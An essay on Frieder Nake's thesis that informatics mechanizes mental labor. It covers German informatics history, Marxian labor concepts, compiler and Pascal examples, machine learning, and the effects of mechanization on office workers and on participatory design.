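# Frieder Nake on informatics as the mechanization of mental labor

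## Nake, German informatics and the origin of the thesis

Frieder Nake, born in Stuttgart in 1938, is a German mathematician and computer scientist who was one of the first people to make art with a computer. Since 1972 he has been a professor at the University of Bremen, where he also wrote about the foundations of informatics (*Informatik*), the German name for computer science as an academic discipline. His thesis is that the subject of informatics is the mechanization of mental labor (*Maschinisierung von Kopfarbeit*), in which people turn work they do in their heads into operations a machine performs. The computer is the general means of doing this because it can carry out any mental activity that someone has described in sufficiently exact rules.

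*Kopfarbeit* is literally "head work", work that consists mainly of thinking, calculating, writing or deciding. A payroll clerk who multiplies the hours worked by the hourly rate, subtracts the tax and writes the result on a slip does mental labor, even though the writing is done by hand. The word for "mechanization" is harder to translate. Nake (1984), in *Human-Machine Interface*, explained that he avoided "mechanisation" because it refers only to the period when machines were mechanical. His translator wrote "machinisation". The ordinary English word is adequate if it also covers electronics and software.

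### From computer graphics to Bremen

Nake studied mathematics at the University of Stuttgart. His 1963 diploma thesis dealt with linear optimization problems whose solutions must be whole numbers, and his 1967 dissertation dealt with the number of real solutions that random systems of equations have. He also attended lectures by Max Bense, a Stuttgart philosopher who wanted to use information theory to give aesthetics a mathematical basis. Bense was also interested in the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce's theory of signs, on which Nake later based his concept of the algorithmic sign. An algorithmic sign is one that a person interprets and a computer processes at the same time.

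In the 1960s Nake wrote programs that drove a drawing machine, the Zuse Graphomat Z64. He first exhibited the drawings in November 1965 in a Stuttgart gallery, alongside those of Georg Nees, and he estimates that he had made 300 to 400 works by 1969. To produce a picture this way, he had to write down in advance, as rules, decisions that a draftsman makes while drawing. One of his 1968 articles is titled "Die Kunstproduktion als Entscheidungsprozeß" (the production of art as a decision process).

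A few years later he published a short polemic, "There Should Be No Computer-Art", in the bulletin of the Computer Arts Society in London. He objected to computer art on moral grounds. The military used computers in the Vietnam War, and companies used them to automate production and put people out of work. He thought artists should not help make such a technology acceptable to the public. By then he was moving to Bremen as professor of computer graphics. The University of Bremen admitted its first informatics students only in the winter of 1978/79, after years of committee work. Its planners criticized degree programs elsewhere for paying too little attention to applications.

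The phrase that became Nake's thesis dates from this interval. His list of publications, *Veröffentlichungen*, includes an eleven-page paper from 1977 called "Informationssysteme als Mittel zur Maschinisierung von Kopfarbeit" (information systems as a means of mechanizing mental labor). It appeared in a University of Hamburg collection, edited by Klaus Brunnstein, on the social effects of large information systems. The 1977 title applies the phrase to one class of computer system. The title of the 1992 chapter for which the phrase is best known, "Informatik und die Maschinisierung von Kopfarbeit", is the first to extend it to the discipline as a whole. In between, Nake applied the idea to his own profession. A 1982 title states that the GOTO command, a jump from one place in a program to another, hinders the industrialization of programmers' work. In 1994 he edited a Bremen report called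 *Zeichen und Gebrauchswert* (sign and use value), with the subtitle "Beiträge zur Maschinisierung von Kopfarbeit" (contributions to the mechanization of mental labor). Its main title joins a word from Peirce to one from Marx.

### A discipline without an agreed subject

The way West Germany acquired informatics explains why a professor of computer graphics felt the need to say what it is about. In July 1968 the federal research minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, opened a conference in Berlin on computers and universities and used the word *Informatik* officially for the first time, for a discipline that did not yet exist. Companies and public offices lacked people trained in data processing, and the government offered universities money to educate them. The name was not yet settled. Nake's list of publications includes a paper, also from July 1968, in which a collective of authors at Stuttgart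 proposed a department of "Computer-Wissenschaften" (computer sciences).

German informatics took its name from the French *informatique*, which the Académie française had defined in 1967 as the science of the rational treatment of information, notably by automatic machines. The definition covered human knowledge and communication in technical, economic and social life. In *The Contest of Faculties*, the computer scientist Wolfgang Coy, who worked in Bremen and later in Berlin, writes that the founders of the German field kept the French name but took the content from American computer science. They left out economic and social questions, including how the rational treatment of information would affect the workforce. Wolfgang Giloi of the Technical University of Berlin wrote in 1969 that *Informatik* had to mean the same as computer science in the United States, but he conceded that the Americans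 had no common understanding of what that was.

Coy's explanation is that the founders, most of them mathematicians and electrical engineers, wanted above all to be independent of the faculties they came from, so they defined their field by what they excluded. They left out cybernetics, semiotics (the study of signs), operations research and a dozen other neighboring fields, as well as business data processing, which industry had asked for. So little was left that informatics proper filled only 18 of the 80 weekly hours in the first two years of the first model curriculum. Nake later put two of the neglected subjects, signs and working conditions, at the center.

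Informatics also faced a conceptual difficulty that was not peculiar to Germany. Nake described it in a position paper for a 2001 workshop, printed in the proceedings by Nake, Rolf and Siefkes, *Informatik*. The American computer scientist Peter Denning had tried to show his colleagues in engineering and the natural sciences that computing was a discipline in its own right, but some other discipline already claimed each concept he offered as its foundation, whether information, algorithm, system, automaton or knowledge. Denning and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra both published on the question in 1989, in what Zeising, Draude and colleagues describe as a controversy over whether computer scientists need a mathematical or an engineering education. Neither answer leaves much room for considering office work such as a payroll clerk's.

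### The search for a theory

In 1988 and 1989 Coy proposed to colleagues that informatics, after some twenty years, should ask what its theory was. Nake recalls that several of them jokingly replied that it already had one, meaning theoretical computer science, the mathematics of computability, formal languages and automata. Coy wanted a different kind of theory, which Peter Bittner summarizes in the same proceedings by Nake and colleagues. It should deal with the effects of technical design on work and other social processes, mark the limits of the field, including the limits of what its practitioners can take responsibility for, and cover the history of its ideas. Coy's slogan was "Für eine Theorie der Informatik!" ("For a theory of informatics!"). According to Nake, the journal *Informatik-Spektrum* bent this call into a question, and it published Coy's article as *Brauchen wir eine Theorie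 der Informatik?* (1989), or "Do we need a theory of informatics?"

The federal research ministry funded a "discourse project" under Coy's direction. A small group wrote papers, quarreled, and met for three workshops in a former castle at Bederkesa in northern Germany. In 1992 Vieweg published the resulting book, *Sichtweisen der Informatik* (views of informatics), whose seven editors included Coy and Nake. Altmetric, a service that tracks references to scholarly works, lists 27 chapters, the third of which is Coy's call. The editors arranged the book in four sections, on foundations, work, culture and ethics.

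Nake's two contributions open and close the section on computers and work. The introduction (pages 119–124) is called "Der Anteil der Arbeit an der Theoriebildung der Informatik" (the part played by labor in forming the theory of informatics), which echoes the title of Friedrich Engels's essay on the part played by labor in the transition from ape to man. In the closing chapter (pages 181–201), on the mechanization of mental labor, Nake argues that people must perform work in a machine-like way before anyone can transfer it to a machine. The chapters in between, by other contributors, cover the cultural history of computer-supported work, software as tool and material, and work in organizations.

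A group that had set out to find one theory thus published a collection of views. In 2001, Nake defended this as a remarkable result. He thought it implied that nobody can find the essence of informatics by looking only at the discipline's basic concepts and methods, since the perceptions of practitioners, funders and the public are part of what the field is. Dirk Siefkes, a Berlin theoretician and another of the seven editors, was less satisfied. In *Theorie der Informatik zwischen den Stühlen*, Siefkes (2007) wrote that the book's sections on foundations and culture concern the science, and those on work and ethics concern its applications. He traces a conflict between the two to the conflict between the people who develop computer systems and the people who have to use them. In his judgment, the title's reference to different "views" makes this conflict look harmless, and the conflict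 is neither raised nor worked on in the book.

This seems right as a criticism of the title, since two views of a thing can coexist where two interests often cannot. It fits Nake's own thesis less well. Siefkes's division puts the chapter with the applications because it is in the section on work, but the chapter is about the discipline itself. If informatics is the mechanization of mental labor, then how a program changes a clerk's job is part of its subject, and nobody can leave that question to a separate department for social consequences.

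### Rival definitions

Wilfried Brauer, a German computer scientist who wrote the standard student guide to informatics, offered a new definition of the field every few years, and Coy traces the series in *Defining Discipline*. In 1978 Brauer called informatics the science of systematic information processing, especially automatic processing. In 1989 he added its applications and the consequences of its use. Both definitions take information as the object of the field and give the reader no reason to ask who processed it before machines did, or under what conditions. Nake's definition raises that question, because labor requires someone to do it.

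Friedrich L. Bauer, one of the founders of the discipline in Germany, came closer. In 1974 he described informatics as an "Ingenieur-Geisteswissenschaft", a cross between engineering and the humanities, and held that its purpose was to free people from the burden of monotonous mental activity. Both he and Nake think that machines take over routine thinking, but they disagree about who gains. Nake acknowledged in 1984 that programmers must have been relieved when they could write "a+b" instead of a string of numerical codes, but added that their employer would have felt a different kind of relief.

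In a more recent thesis similar to Nake's, Hilty (2017), in *Grundlagenforschung in der Informatik*, describes informatics as a research program for automating mental activities, after centuries in which people automated physical ones. "Activities" is a milder term than "labor", since it also covers things people aren't paid for, such as solving a crossword. By 2001, Nake himself was relaxed about the choice, writing that informatics starts with the mechanization of mental labor, "or of mental activity, for all I care". I would not take this concession at face value, because the argument in the earlier texts depends on wages, employers and productivity, and needs labor in Karl Marx's sense.

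### The terms from Marx

Marx calls the work people are doing now living labor, and the past work stored in machines and other products dead labor. Someone who scrubs shirts in a tub performs living labor. A washing machine contains the past work of the engineers who designed it and the workers who assembled it, and with every load this dead labor replaces some of the scrubbing. Nake applied this distinction to mental work. He wrote in 1984 that whoever uses a computer and its programs transfers mental work to a machine, which turns living mental work into dead mental work.

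The other pair of terms, formal and real subsumption, describes how capital takes command of work. Under formal subsumption, capital takes over existing work without changing how it is done. A tailor who used to sell his own coats now sews for a merchant's wage, with the same needle and in the same order of steps. The merchant can get more out of him mainly by making him sew longer. Under real subsumption, capital reorganizes the work process. The merchant, now a factory owner, divides the making of a coat into forty operations, seats a worker at a machine for each, and lets the machines set the pace. He gets more coats out of every hour, and no worker needs to know how to make a whole coat.

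For a long time, most office work resembled the tailor's first situation. The firm bought the clerk's day, but the clerk knew how to do the job and largely decided the order of the steps. In 1984, Nake claimed that the real subsumption of mental work had now been "initiated", and he took office automation as his case.

In 2001 Nake applied the same vocabulary to his own discipline. He wrote that all engineering disciplines tend to come under the command of capital, and that this is plain to see in informatics, which arose because the government wanted a field to receive targeted research funding and which was close to industry from the start. Coy's history supports the point about state funding but not the one about industry. The first professors largely ignored industry's demand for graduates who knew the programming language COBOL and could run an IBM operating system.

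## How mental labor becomes a machine operation

In *Das algorithmische Zeichen*, Nake (2001) writes that for a machine to take over a piece of mental labor, someone need only construct a "correlate" of the activity in the form of special software. The machine's operation does not have to resemble what went on in the person's head. In his 1992 chapter, Nake argues that people must first work in a machine-like way. Reconstructing the steps, in the order given in the 2001 paper and with examples from the 1984 essay, makes this argument easier to understand.

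### From an activity to a program

Suppose a gardener has ten meters of board and wants to use all of it to edge a rectangular bed of six square meters. He could find the lengths of the sides by laying out string and trying. Before a machine can find them, someone has to isolate this question from the rest of his work, such as judging the soil and the light, and then describe it: two adjoining sides add up to five meters, and their product is six. With x for one side, this is x(5 − x) = 6, or x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The equation no longer refers to the bed and fits any two numbers whose sum is five and whose product is six. A programmer replaces the particular numbers with letters, so that one set of rules covers every equation of the form ax² + bx + c = 0, and writes the rules as a program, which a computer executes.

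Nake mentions the stages by which mental labor becomes a machine operation only in passing, without listing them. In 1984 he wrote that the endpoints are always "formalized, generalized, and machinised activities", and in 2001 that individual mental activities pass to the computer in formalized and then in mechanized form. *Computertechnik* (Brödner 2026), an essay on failed computer projects that draws on Nake's theory of signs, divides the process more finely. In the first step, semiotization, the people involved describe in precise words the practice they want. In formalization, they remove the meanings that depend on the situation, leaving only standard operations and the conditions for them. In algorithmization, they turn these operations into data and procedures that a machine can execute unaided.

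Anything left out of the description is also missing from the machine's operation. In 2022 the city of Münster installed a program that assigned each child a place in a nursery. Siblings had usually gone to the same nursery, but the program separated them, and the youth office stopped it after complaints. The office was surprised and thought this was a system error. Brödner blames the people in charge, who had not analyzed how places were really allocated and had chosen a matching procedure from 1962 that could not account for siblings.

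Mental labor is suited to this treatment because much of it already works with signs. *Remix Aesthetics and Semiotic Animals*, an essay Nake wrote with the media artist Mark Amerika, counts blueprints, laws and works of art among the documents that mental labor produces and relies on. Where no such documents exist, someone has to make them, which Nake described as reality having to grow a skin of signs.

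### What the compiler took over

Nake's first example in 1984 is the addition of two numbers, a and b, on an early computer. The programmer had to write something like this:

```
0100 10
0102 15
```

In each line the first number is the address of a place in the computer's memory, and the second is the code for an operation. Code 10 fetches the number stored at address 100, and code 15 adds the number stored at address 102. If the two places hold 7 and 5, the result is 12. To write these lines, the programmer had to break the formula into single operations, find their codes, decide where in memory to keep a and b, and replace the letters with addresses. On a machine that kept its commands on a rotating magnetic drum, he might also have to calculate where on the drum each command should go. If a command had just passed the reading head when the machine needed it, the machine had to wait almost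 a full turn.

In a higher programming language, a programmer writes "a+b", and a compiler translates it into machine commands. To do this, the compiler breaks up formulas, allocates storage and optimizes the sequence of instructions. People who knew how to do these steps for one formula worked out how to do them for any formula and wrote the method down as a program. This is why Nake calls compilers the "clotted form" of the mental labor of translation, where English versions of Marx usually have "congealed". Dead labor replaces living labor each time the compiler runs.

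Nake adds that the mechanization of programming often precedes that of other mental labor. Programming was an easy place to begin, which fits the argument of the 1992 chapter. Someone who looks up the code for "+" and writes 15 is already working like a machine. He follows a fixed rule without judgment, so he or a colleague can state the rule completely.

### From the "how" to the "what"

The second example is the quadratic equation. In Pascal, a higher language that was in wide use at the time, Nake's procedure comes down to this, here with the two cases in reverse order and the square root on a line of its own:

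```
d := b*b - 4*a*c;
if d < 0 then
  writeln('no real solution')
else begin
  root := sqrt(d);
  x1 := (-b + root) / (2*a);
  x2 := (-b - root) / (2*a)
end
```

The sign ":=" stores the value on the right under the name on the left, the asterisk multiplies, and "sqrt" takes a square root. For the gardener's bed, a = 1, b = −5 and c = 6. The first line gives d = 25 − 24 = 1. Because d is not negative, the machine skips the message and takes the square root of d, which is also 1. The last two assignments give x1 = (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and x2 = (5 − 1)/2 = 2. The bed measures three meters by two. If the gardener had wanted seven square meters from the same board, c would be 7 and d would be −3, and the program would print its message.

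The compiler takes care of the addresses and codes here too. But the programmer still has to know the solution formula, see that the machine needs d before it can compute x1, and provide for the case in which d is negative. Nake objected that such a program describes the "how" rather than the "what". It should be enough, he thought, to state how the variables are related and ask for one of them:

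```
a·x² + b·x + c = 0
Compute x
```

In a note he wrote that "functional" programming languages already made this possible. He expected further steps from logic languages such as Prolog, for which the Japanese "fifth generation" computer project was building special machines. He gave functional languages too much credit. With them the programmer doesn't have to arrange assignments, but somebody still has to supply a method for solving the equation. A system that accepts the two lines above can solve them because its developers built such a method into it. The system now contains the solution formula that the programmer used to have to know, just as the compiler had come to contain the rules for allocating storage.

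Nake generalizes from this example by distinguishing three levels of language. L<sub>I</sub> is the level at which someone formulates the problem, here the equation and the request to compute x. L<sub>0</sub> is the machine language, with its numbered commands. L, the higher programming language, lies between them. The compiler translates from L to L<sub>0</sub>, but a person has to translate from L<sub>I</sub> to L "in the head". For Nake, progress consists in raising L closer to L<sub>I</sub>, so that people have less to translate themselves.

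This measure of progress gives only an order. It places Pascal above numbered commands and the bare equation above Pascal, but it has no unit for the distance between them. It also covers only the work from L<sub>I</sub> onward. The gardener must first get from his boards to an equation, and a better programming language does not shorten that part of the work unless it also accepts descriptions of gardens.

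### Text at rest, machine in operation

The Pascal lines can calculate the sides of flower beds only after someone has compiled them and started the program. Before that, a reader can study them on paper and may notice that they fail when a is 0. The equation is then bx + c = 0, which a schoolchild can solve, but the program would try to divide by zero.

In 2001 Nake treated this double character as the peculiarity of software. At rest, software is descriptive text, and it has the features of a machine only in operation. He considered the sentence "software is a machine" wrong, or at least problematic. Someone who lays a piece of software on the table and looks for the power switch will fail, and so will someone who tries to read it aloud like other texts. It differs from other texts in that a computer can execute it. Amerika and Nake more loosely call a program text and machine at the same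 time.

Most machines have to be built after they are described. An engineer draws a loom, and then metalworkers build it. With software, the general part of the machine, the computer, already exists, and the description supplies the part specific to the task. Someone who has formalized an activity completely has therefore done most of the work of mechanizing it. Brödner quotes a similar 1992 formula by the computer scientist Christiane Floyd, which says that informatics makes operational form explicit and then makes it available in a form that operates by itself.

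The text also describes more than a single run of the machine. In 1984 Nake defined a program as a static description of a class of dynamic processes, from which the user selects one by setting values. The Pascal procedure describes a calculation for every choice of a, b and c, and the gardener's three numbers specify one of them. This is what "generalized" means in Nake's formula. It is also much of the reason programs are economically interesting, because the programmer works out the procedure once and his employer can use it for every later equation.

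### The limits of a universal machine

Nake wrote in 1984 that the computer can perform any practical computable function if someone programs it suitably. He described such a function as "a mental activity that can be formalized" and called the computer the universal machine for activities of this kind. A car, by contrast, turns fuel into motion and is of little use for anything else.

The restriction in Nake's parenthesis concerns activities that nobody has described exactly enough. In 1984 he counted office work among them, because the formalization that its automation required did not exist. The mathematical universality of the computer goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that a single machine can carry out the rules of any other machine of the same kind if it receives those rules as input. His proof does not establish which human activities follow such rules. Turing also proved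 that no program can solve certain exactly stated problems, but this is a different limit from Nake's. Brödner reaches a restriction similar to Nake's by considering the hardware. He argues that only the binary circuits are universal, and that someone has to make the effort to determine a program for each task.

The restriction may be empty. If "can be formalized" only means "a computer can do it", then the computer is universal for whatever computers can do, which nobody would dispute. Nake's claim has content only if we can check for formalization separately, by asking whether people described the activity in explicit rules before a machine performed it. The addition and the quadratic equation pass this test. It is much less clear whether a translation program that learned from millions of translated sentences passes.

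### Systems trained on data

Brödner regards machine learning as a way around the labor of modeling. The developers choose a function with a complicated structure, leave its parameters open, and let a procedure adjust them until the function fits the data as well as possible, instead of working out from the practice which function the computer should calculate. The procedure is meant to minimize a "loss function", which measures the error. In a neural network, backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributes to that error.

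An example with one parameter shows the principle. Suppose a payroll record shows that a packer filled 2 crates and received 6 euros. The developer does not know the rate and assumes only that pay equals w times the number of crates, with w = 1 as a first guess. The function then yields 2 euros, which is 4 too few. With the square of the error as the loss, the loss is 16. Its slope at this point is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the loss falls if w rises. The procedure raises w by a tenth of the slope's magnitude, to 2.6. The function now yields 5.20 euros, and the loss is 0.64. Another round brings w to 2.92, and further rounds bring it closer to 3, the clerk's rate per crate, which nobody entered into the program.

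A neural network has many such parameters, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to those sums, and passes the results to the next layer. In a language model, the numbers represent pieces of text, and training adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a high probability to the piece that comes next in a huge collection of writing. According to Brödner, developers choose the number of layers and nodes from experience and by trial and error, without a theory of the task.

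Much of this is formalized in the strict sense. People have written down how to turn text into numbers, what arithmetic each layer performs, how to measure the error and how to change the weights, but not how to do the work itself. A translator may be unable to explain why one near-synonym is better than another, and the developers don't ask for an explanation. They supply examples of finished translations and a measure of error.

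The trained weights fall between the two. They are exact numbers, and the computer's arithmetic with them is as explicit as the Pascal procedure, but they do not describe the activity in a form that people can follow. The clerk would recognize the 3 as his own rate, whereas people can rarely recognize anything like this among billions of weights. Such software still works as a machine when it runs, though it is very hard to read as text.

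Brödner answers that algorithms control neural networks just as they control other computer systems. That is correct, but it supports the premise only in a trivial sense. He also expects systems built without modeling to be useful only for narrow tasks, which would make them a minor exception to Nake's rule. This expectation no longer holds. Given the gardener's question in ordinary words, current models set up the equation and write the Pascal procedure. They carry out both the translation from L<sub>I</sub> to L, which Nake located in the head, and the step before it.

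Nake has a better reply, though he did not develop it as an answer to this objection. The preface to *Algorithmen & Zeichen*, a 2021 collection of his texts, quotes him describing Big Data and artificial intelligence as the measuring of everything that leads to data. He adds that algorithmizing a phenomenon presupposes that someone has already made it computable. Applied to trained systems, this means that formalization now happens at a different point. Before the fitting can start, someone has to count the crates and record the payments, or store translations as strings of characters and match them with their originals. Even a program that learns chess only by playing against itself needs a written statement of the legal moves and what counts as winning.

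The reply holds, but it means that the argument of the 1992 chapter no longer works as a general condition. In these cases people formalize the material, the result and the standard of success, while the know-how that leads from the material to the result can remain unstated. The argument still fits the compiler and the payroll program. But the translators whose sentences went into the training data did not have to translate in a machine-like way, because it was enough to leave their translations in a usable form.

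What a computer can take over has also changed. In 1984, it depended on whether someone could state the rules of an activity. For a trained system, it depends on whether there are enough records of the activity or someone can score the results. If a clerk could spot forged invoices but not explain how, Nake's programmer would have had no rules to write down, but a developer could now train a system on ten thousand old invoices marked with the clerk's decisions.

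## What mechanization does to workers and their knowledge

Once a program can pick out forged invoices, the firm that owns it no longer depends on the clerk who was skilled at spotting them. The firm may keep employing him, but other people can now do that part of his job by operating the program, so he has less bargaining power when he asks for a raise. Nake's 1984 essay argues more generally that transferring mental labor to machines lowers the value of mental labor power, which in turn changes who controls the work.

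### How programs cheapen mental labor

Labor power is Marx's term for the ability to work, which a worker sells for a wage. Its value is what it costs to produce and maintain this ability, including food, housing and any training the job requires. Suppose the things a worker consumes in a day take five hours to produce, and he works for eight. His employer gains the product of the other three hours. If better farming and weaving reduce the five hours to four, the worker can eat and dress as before, while the employer now gains the product of four hours. Marx called this kind of gain relative surplus value.

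Nake seems to have had this mechanism in mind when he compared computer science to agriculture. He wrote that just as rising productivity lowers the value of labor power in general, rising productivity in programming lowers the value of mental labor power, at least as long as mental labor cannot do without computers.

The comparison has a gap, because a clerk buys bread out of his wages but his employer buys the programs, so cheaper programs do not make it any cheaper to feed a clerk. Training supports the conclusion better. A payroll clerk who calculates by hand may need three years to learn the tax rules, while someone who only types hours into a program may need three months. The second clerk's labor power therefore costs less to produce, and the employer can choose among many more applicants. Nake does not make this version of the argument, but he relies on something like it when he writes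 that an office computer lowers the qualifications people need.

### Programming as industrial work

Programmers mechanized other people's work, and their own work was mechanized too. The compiler had already taken over part of it, and Nake noted in 1984 that the methods, organization and languages of programming had changed profoundly within fifteen years.

One dispute of that period concerned the GOTO command. In *Go To Statement Considered Harmful*, Dijkstra (1968) reported that programmers who used the command more densely were worse at their work, and he wanted to abolish it in all higher-level languages. Nake interpreted the dispute in economic terms in a 1982 paper, published by the Austrian Computer Society, on GOTO as an obstacle to industrialized programming.

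A payroll program shows how the goto command could hinder industrialization. If the program jumps into the middle of the tax calculation from a dozen places, nobody can safely change that calculation without knowing the rest of the program. If the calculation is a closed block with one entrance and one exit, a manager can assign it to one programmer and the overtime rules to another, and can replace either of them without stopping the project. This would be real subsumption in the strict sense, because the work itself takes a form that suits the employer. But closed blocks also help the programmer, because they are easier to understand and correct, and Dijkstra's reasons for wanting better programs did not depend on who employed the programmers.

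### An office computer for 100,000 marks

Nake's main example in 1984 is the automation of office work. Office workers prepare texts and forms, and they file, copy, update, evaluate and pass on information. Developers could automate each of these tasks separately, but the resulting systems might not be compatible. Nake saw integrating them as the real task. This required networks of computers, "knowledge-based" systems and an interface that was simple to use but still gave access to everything.

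The most advanced product on the market was the Star, from the Xerox research center in Palo Alto, California. Its users pointed at small pictures on the screen and only occasionally typed. They printed a page by pointing at a picture of a printer, and deleted a document by pointing at it and then at a picture of a wastebasket. The screen always showed their options, so they did not have to memorize commands. According to Nake, Xerox had spent about thirty "human-years" on this interface, with the aim that "simple things should be simple; complex things should be possible".

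Those thirty years of design work are a good example of dead labor. If Xerox sold a thousand machines, each would account for little more than a week of that work, but every buyer could use the result of all thirty years. The Star was still expensive at well over 100,000 marks, nearly three years' pay for a clerk who earned 35,000. But Apple was already selling a similar system, the Lisa, for around 30,000 marks, less than one year of the same clerk's pay.

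Nake granted that the Star could be a pleasure to work with. He also wrote that it lowered the qualifications workers needed and made jobs superfluous, and concluded that the real subsumption of mental work had begun. He gave no figures for either effect. His one observation from practice is that higher-ranking employees at a bank in Hamburg were said to use the system too. This supports his claim about jobs but not his claim about qualifications. A manager who writes and prints his own letters takes over some of the typist's work and may no longer need a typist, but he needs no less skill than before.

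### Knowledge that no single clerk has

The model for taking over workers' knowledge came from the factory. Frederick W. Taylor, an American engineer, studied manual work in the decades around 1900. Knaut and Pohle (2015), in *Die dunkle Seite der Macht*, describe his method as breaking human work into the smallest possible steps, which managers could then measure and optimize. The workers' actions became simpler, and their skills declined. Schmiede (2015), in *Homo faber digitalis?*, emphasizes that Taylor's "scientific management" took knowledge from the workers and concentrated it in a new layer of managers and organizers.

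Nake wrote that in the office, managers and engineers again had to realize that they knew nothing, and that this time the knowledge was harder to get. The workers Taylor studied had at least known their own jobs, but American research indicated that knowledge of office work was spread over several people. Nake cites a 1980 survey by Ellis and Nutt for this research. Experienced staff taught newcomers indirectly, correcting a careless mistake with a joke or a passing remark. In some offices, people chatted between desks all day, much of it about the cases at hand.

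Suppose one payroll clerk knows that a certain foreman rounds hours up, and a colleague knows which of the foreman's men work nights. They notice a wrong pay slip only because they talk. An analyst who interviews them separately gets two correct descriptions of the work but misses the check that their talking provides. A system built from these descriptions would make the office less reliable, and Nake reported that the automators feared such a loss of efficiency. Reportedly, no system had yet removed informal structures like this, except in text editing.

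This considerably limits the claim about real subsumption. Capital had brought a new machine into the office, but it did not yet control the knowledge needed to run the office. Schmiede's account allows for this. He rejects the idea that real subsumption makes workers behave like trained apes. In his view, economic pressure limits what they can do, and they often adapt to it with strategies of their own.

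Nake's obstacle also depended on how people in offices communicated. A joke across two desks left no record, but colleagues who settle a case by e-mail leave text that their employer can store and a developer can use to train a system. Sometimes users supply the knowledge directly. Krotz (2022) describes in *Die Teilung geistiger Arbeit per Computer* how Facebook showed users a machine translation of a Spanish message and then asked them to rate it. In his view, this turned them into unpaid workers who trained the company's software. Taylor had to watch people at work, whereas Facebook collects users' judgments as they use the service. A rating still leaves out most of what an experienced colleague could explain.

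### Cheaper work, and more of it

The issue of the journal *Kursbuch* that carried Nake's essay also carried a different view from Johann Makowsky of the Technion in Israel, who held that computers change the dimensions of work, such as its speed and volume, but not its kind. In *1984: Brave New Work*, Makowsky (1984) recalled learning to program in 1967. He and his fellow students imagined an office, of a kind that existed in the nineteenth century, where 200 to 1,000 mathematicians worked with slide rules or mechanical calculators. Someone had to draw up a plan that specified each person's task and where to send the results. Makowsky argued that writing a program is basically the same as drawing up this plan, and that optimizing the program means removing waiting times and unnecessary steps.

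Krotz goes back further, to the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony, who organized people to compute tables at low cost, and to Charles Babbage, who developed de Prony's idea into a general theory of the division of mental labor. These cases support Nake's view that people work in a machine-like way before a machine takes over, but they count against his dating of the change. If planners were already prescribing each step to human calculators, the reorganization of mental labor began before office computers, which only extended it to people whose work had not yet been planned this way.

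Makowsky's formula makes the disagreement sound wider than it is. He also believed that a shift in dimensions can make familiar economic concepts meaningless. His example was the money supply, which is a useful concept only as long as something limits how fast money circulates. He thought it was no longer very useful once banks could use computers to lend and transfer the same money many times over.

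Makowsky's account of the printing trade is the better test of Nake's argument about value. The printers' union fought the new text-processing technology, but Makowsky thought it should have tried to monopolize its use. Trained typesetters lost their jobs to untrained typists who earned less, as Nake's argument predicts. Yet Makowsky added that far more people worldwide were now working in text processing than ever before. The value of a skill can therefore collapse while employment in the field grows. If he is right about the union, the typesetters' fate also depended on how they responded to the technology.

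Schmiede explains why employment need not fall. Hours worked equal output divided by output per hour. A payroll office that produces 1,000 slips at 10 an hour needs 100 hours. If a program raises the rate to 40 an hour, the office needs only 25 hours, but if the firm also takes on other companies' payrolls and has to produce 4,000 slips, it needs 100 hours again. In the two decades after the Second World War, output tended to grow faster than productivity, and employment rose while the working week became shorter. New industries that nobody predicted may also appear. According to Schmiede, a well-known forecast by the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne also infers effects on jobs directly from technology. It examined 702 occupations and placed 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation.

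Demand can even raise the price of the skill that a program was supposed to cheapen. If compilers make software affordable for many more firms, these firms will compete for programmers, whose wages may rise even though each program takes less work. Nake's argument concerns value in Marx's sense, and wages can stay above that value for a long time when skilled people are scarce. This makes the argument hard to refute quickly, but also less useful for predicting what an office worker will earn. Total employment figures cannot test the claim. One would have to follow a single occupation and see whether people need less training for it after mechanization and are then paid less. Typesetters meet both conditions in Makowsky's account, though he gives no numbers.

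### Who should own the programs

When Nake wrote, many West Germans believed that work was running out. Unemployment had doubled to over two million by the early 1980s, and Schmiede recalls that almost everyone at the German sociologists' congress of 1982 shared this belief. Nake was more cautious, and left open whether the classic concepts of work and the working society would survive Japan's fifth generation project, which he described as an attack on the mental labor that was still living. He also asked whether information processing had spread far enough for a full Marxist critique, or whether critics should settle for fragments for now.

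Nake also thought that the technology could have more than one outcome. He adopted the social philosopher André Gorz's view that automation is "socially ambivalent" and microelectronics an "open" technology. This is hard to reconcile with another phrase he quotes with approval, that software is "work organization cast into technical functional mechanisms". A program that fixes who may approve an invoice and in what order people must work is much less open than the chip it runs on. The two statements are compatible if Gorz's applies to the hardware and to programs that nobody has written yet.

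Nake then asked whether it was not overdue to transfer the means of production from private owners to society. The question relies on Marx's argument that production increasingly depends on the cooperation of many people, while a few own the means of production. Mental labor seemed to Nake to be moving in this direction. Mechanization put more distance between the producers and their product, which existed for them only as a description, but it also opened up areas of work they could not reach before.

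Makowsky used a story about the pyramids to ask who owns the additional information that stored data yield. The slaves who build the pyramids live in several villages, and a supplier regularly brings them laying hens. If he delivers every load one day late, nobody notices, and he can sell a day's eggs on the black market. Makowsky saw a similar gain in stored data, since a bank can learn things from its customers' combined payments that it couldn't learn from any single payment. He compared this additional information to surplus value.

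A change of owner would determine who gets the gains, but it would not by itself change the clerk's daily work, because a publicly owned office could run the same program, with the same prescribed steps, as a private one. Anyone who believes that software is organized work must also ask how to design it differently.

### From ownership to design

Nake was at first skeptical about reform from within. In a 1980 title he declared that participation cannot reconcile the conflicting interests of employees and their employer, and "Aussteigen, sabotieren oder was?" (drop out, sabotage or what?) followed in 1983. From 1986 on, a third possibility dominates the relevant titles in his list of publications. With Doris Köhler, Heidi Schelhowe-Heyl and Ludwig Voet, he wrote about "orientation toward use values" in the design of information technology, using document production as the example. Use value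 is Marx's term for what a thing is good for, as opposed to what it sells for. By this standard, a text system is good if it helps the people who write with it, whether or not it lets the firm employ fewer typists.

The German word for design in these titles is *Gestaltung*, which also means shaping. Hellige (1995), in *Technikgestaltung*, regards the idea of "shaping" technology as specifically German, but Scandinavian researchers were pursuing a similar aim with trade unions. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, traces this work to Kristen Nygaard's collaboration with the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union and connects it with a commitment to industrial democracy. Workers helped design the systems they would use, so the design drew on their skills with their consent and, ideally, for their benefit, whereas Taylor had studied skill to make managers independent of it.

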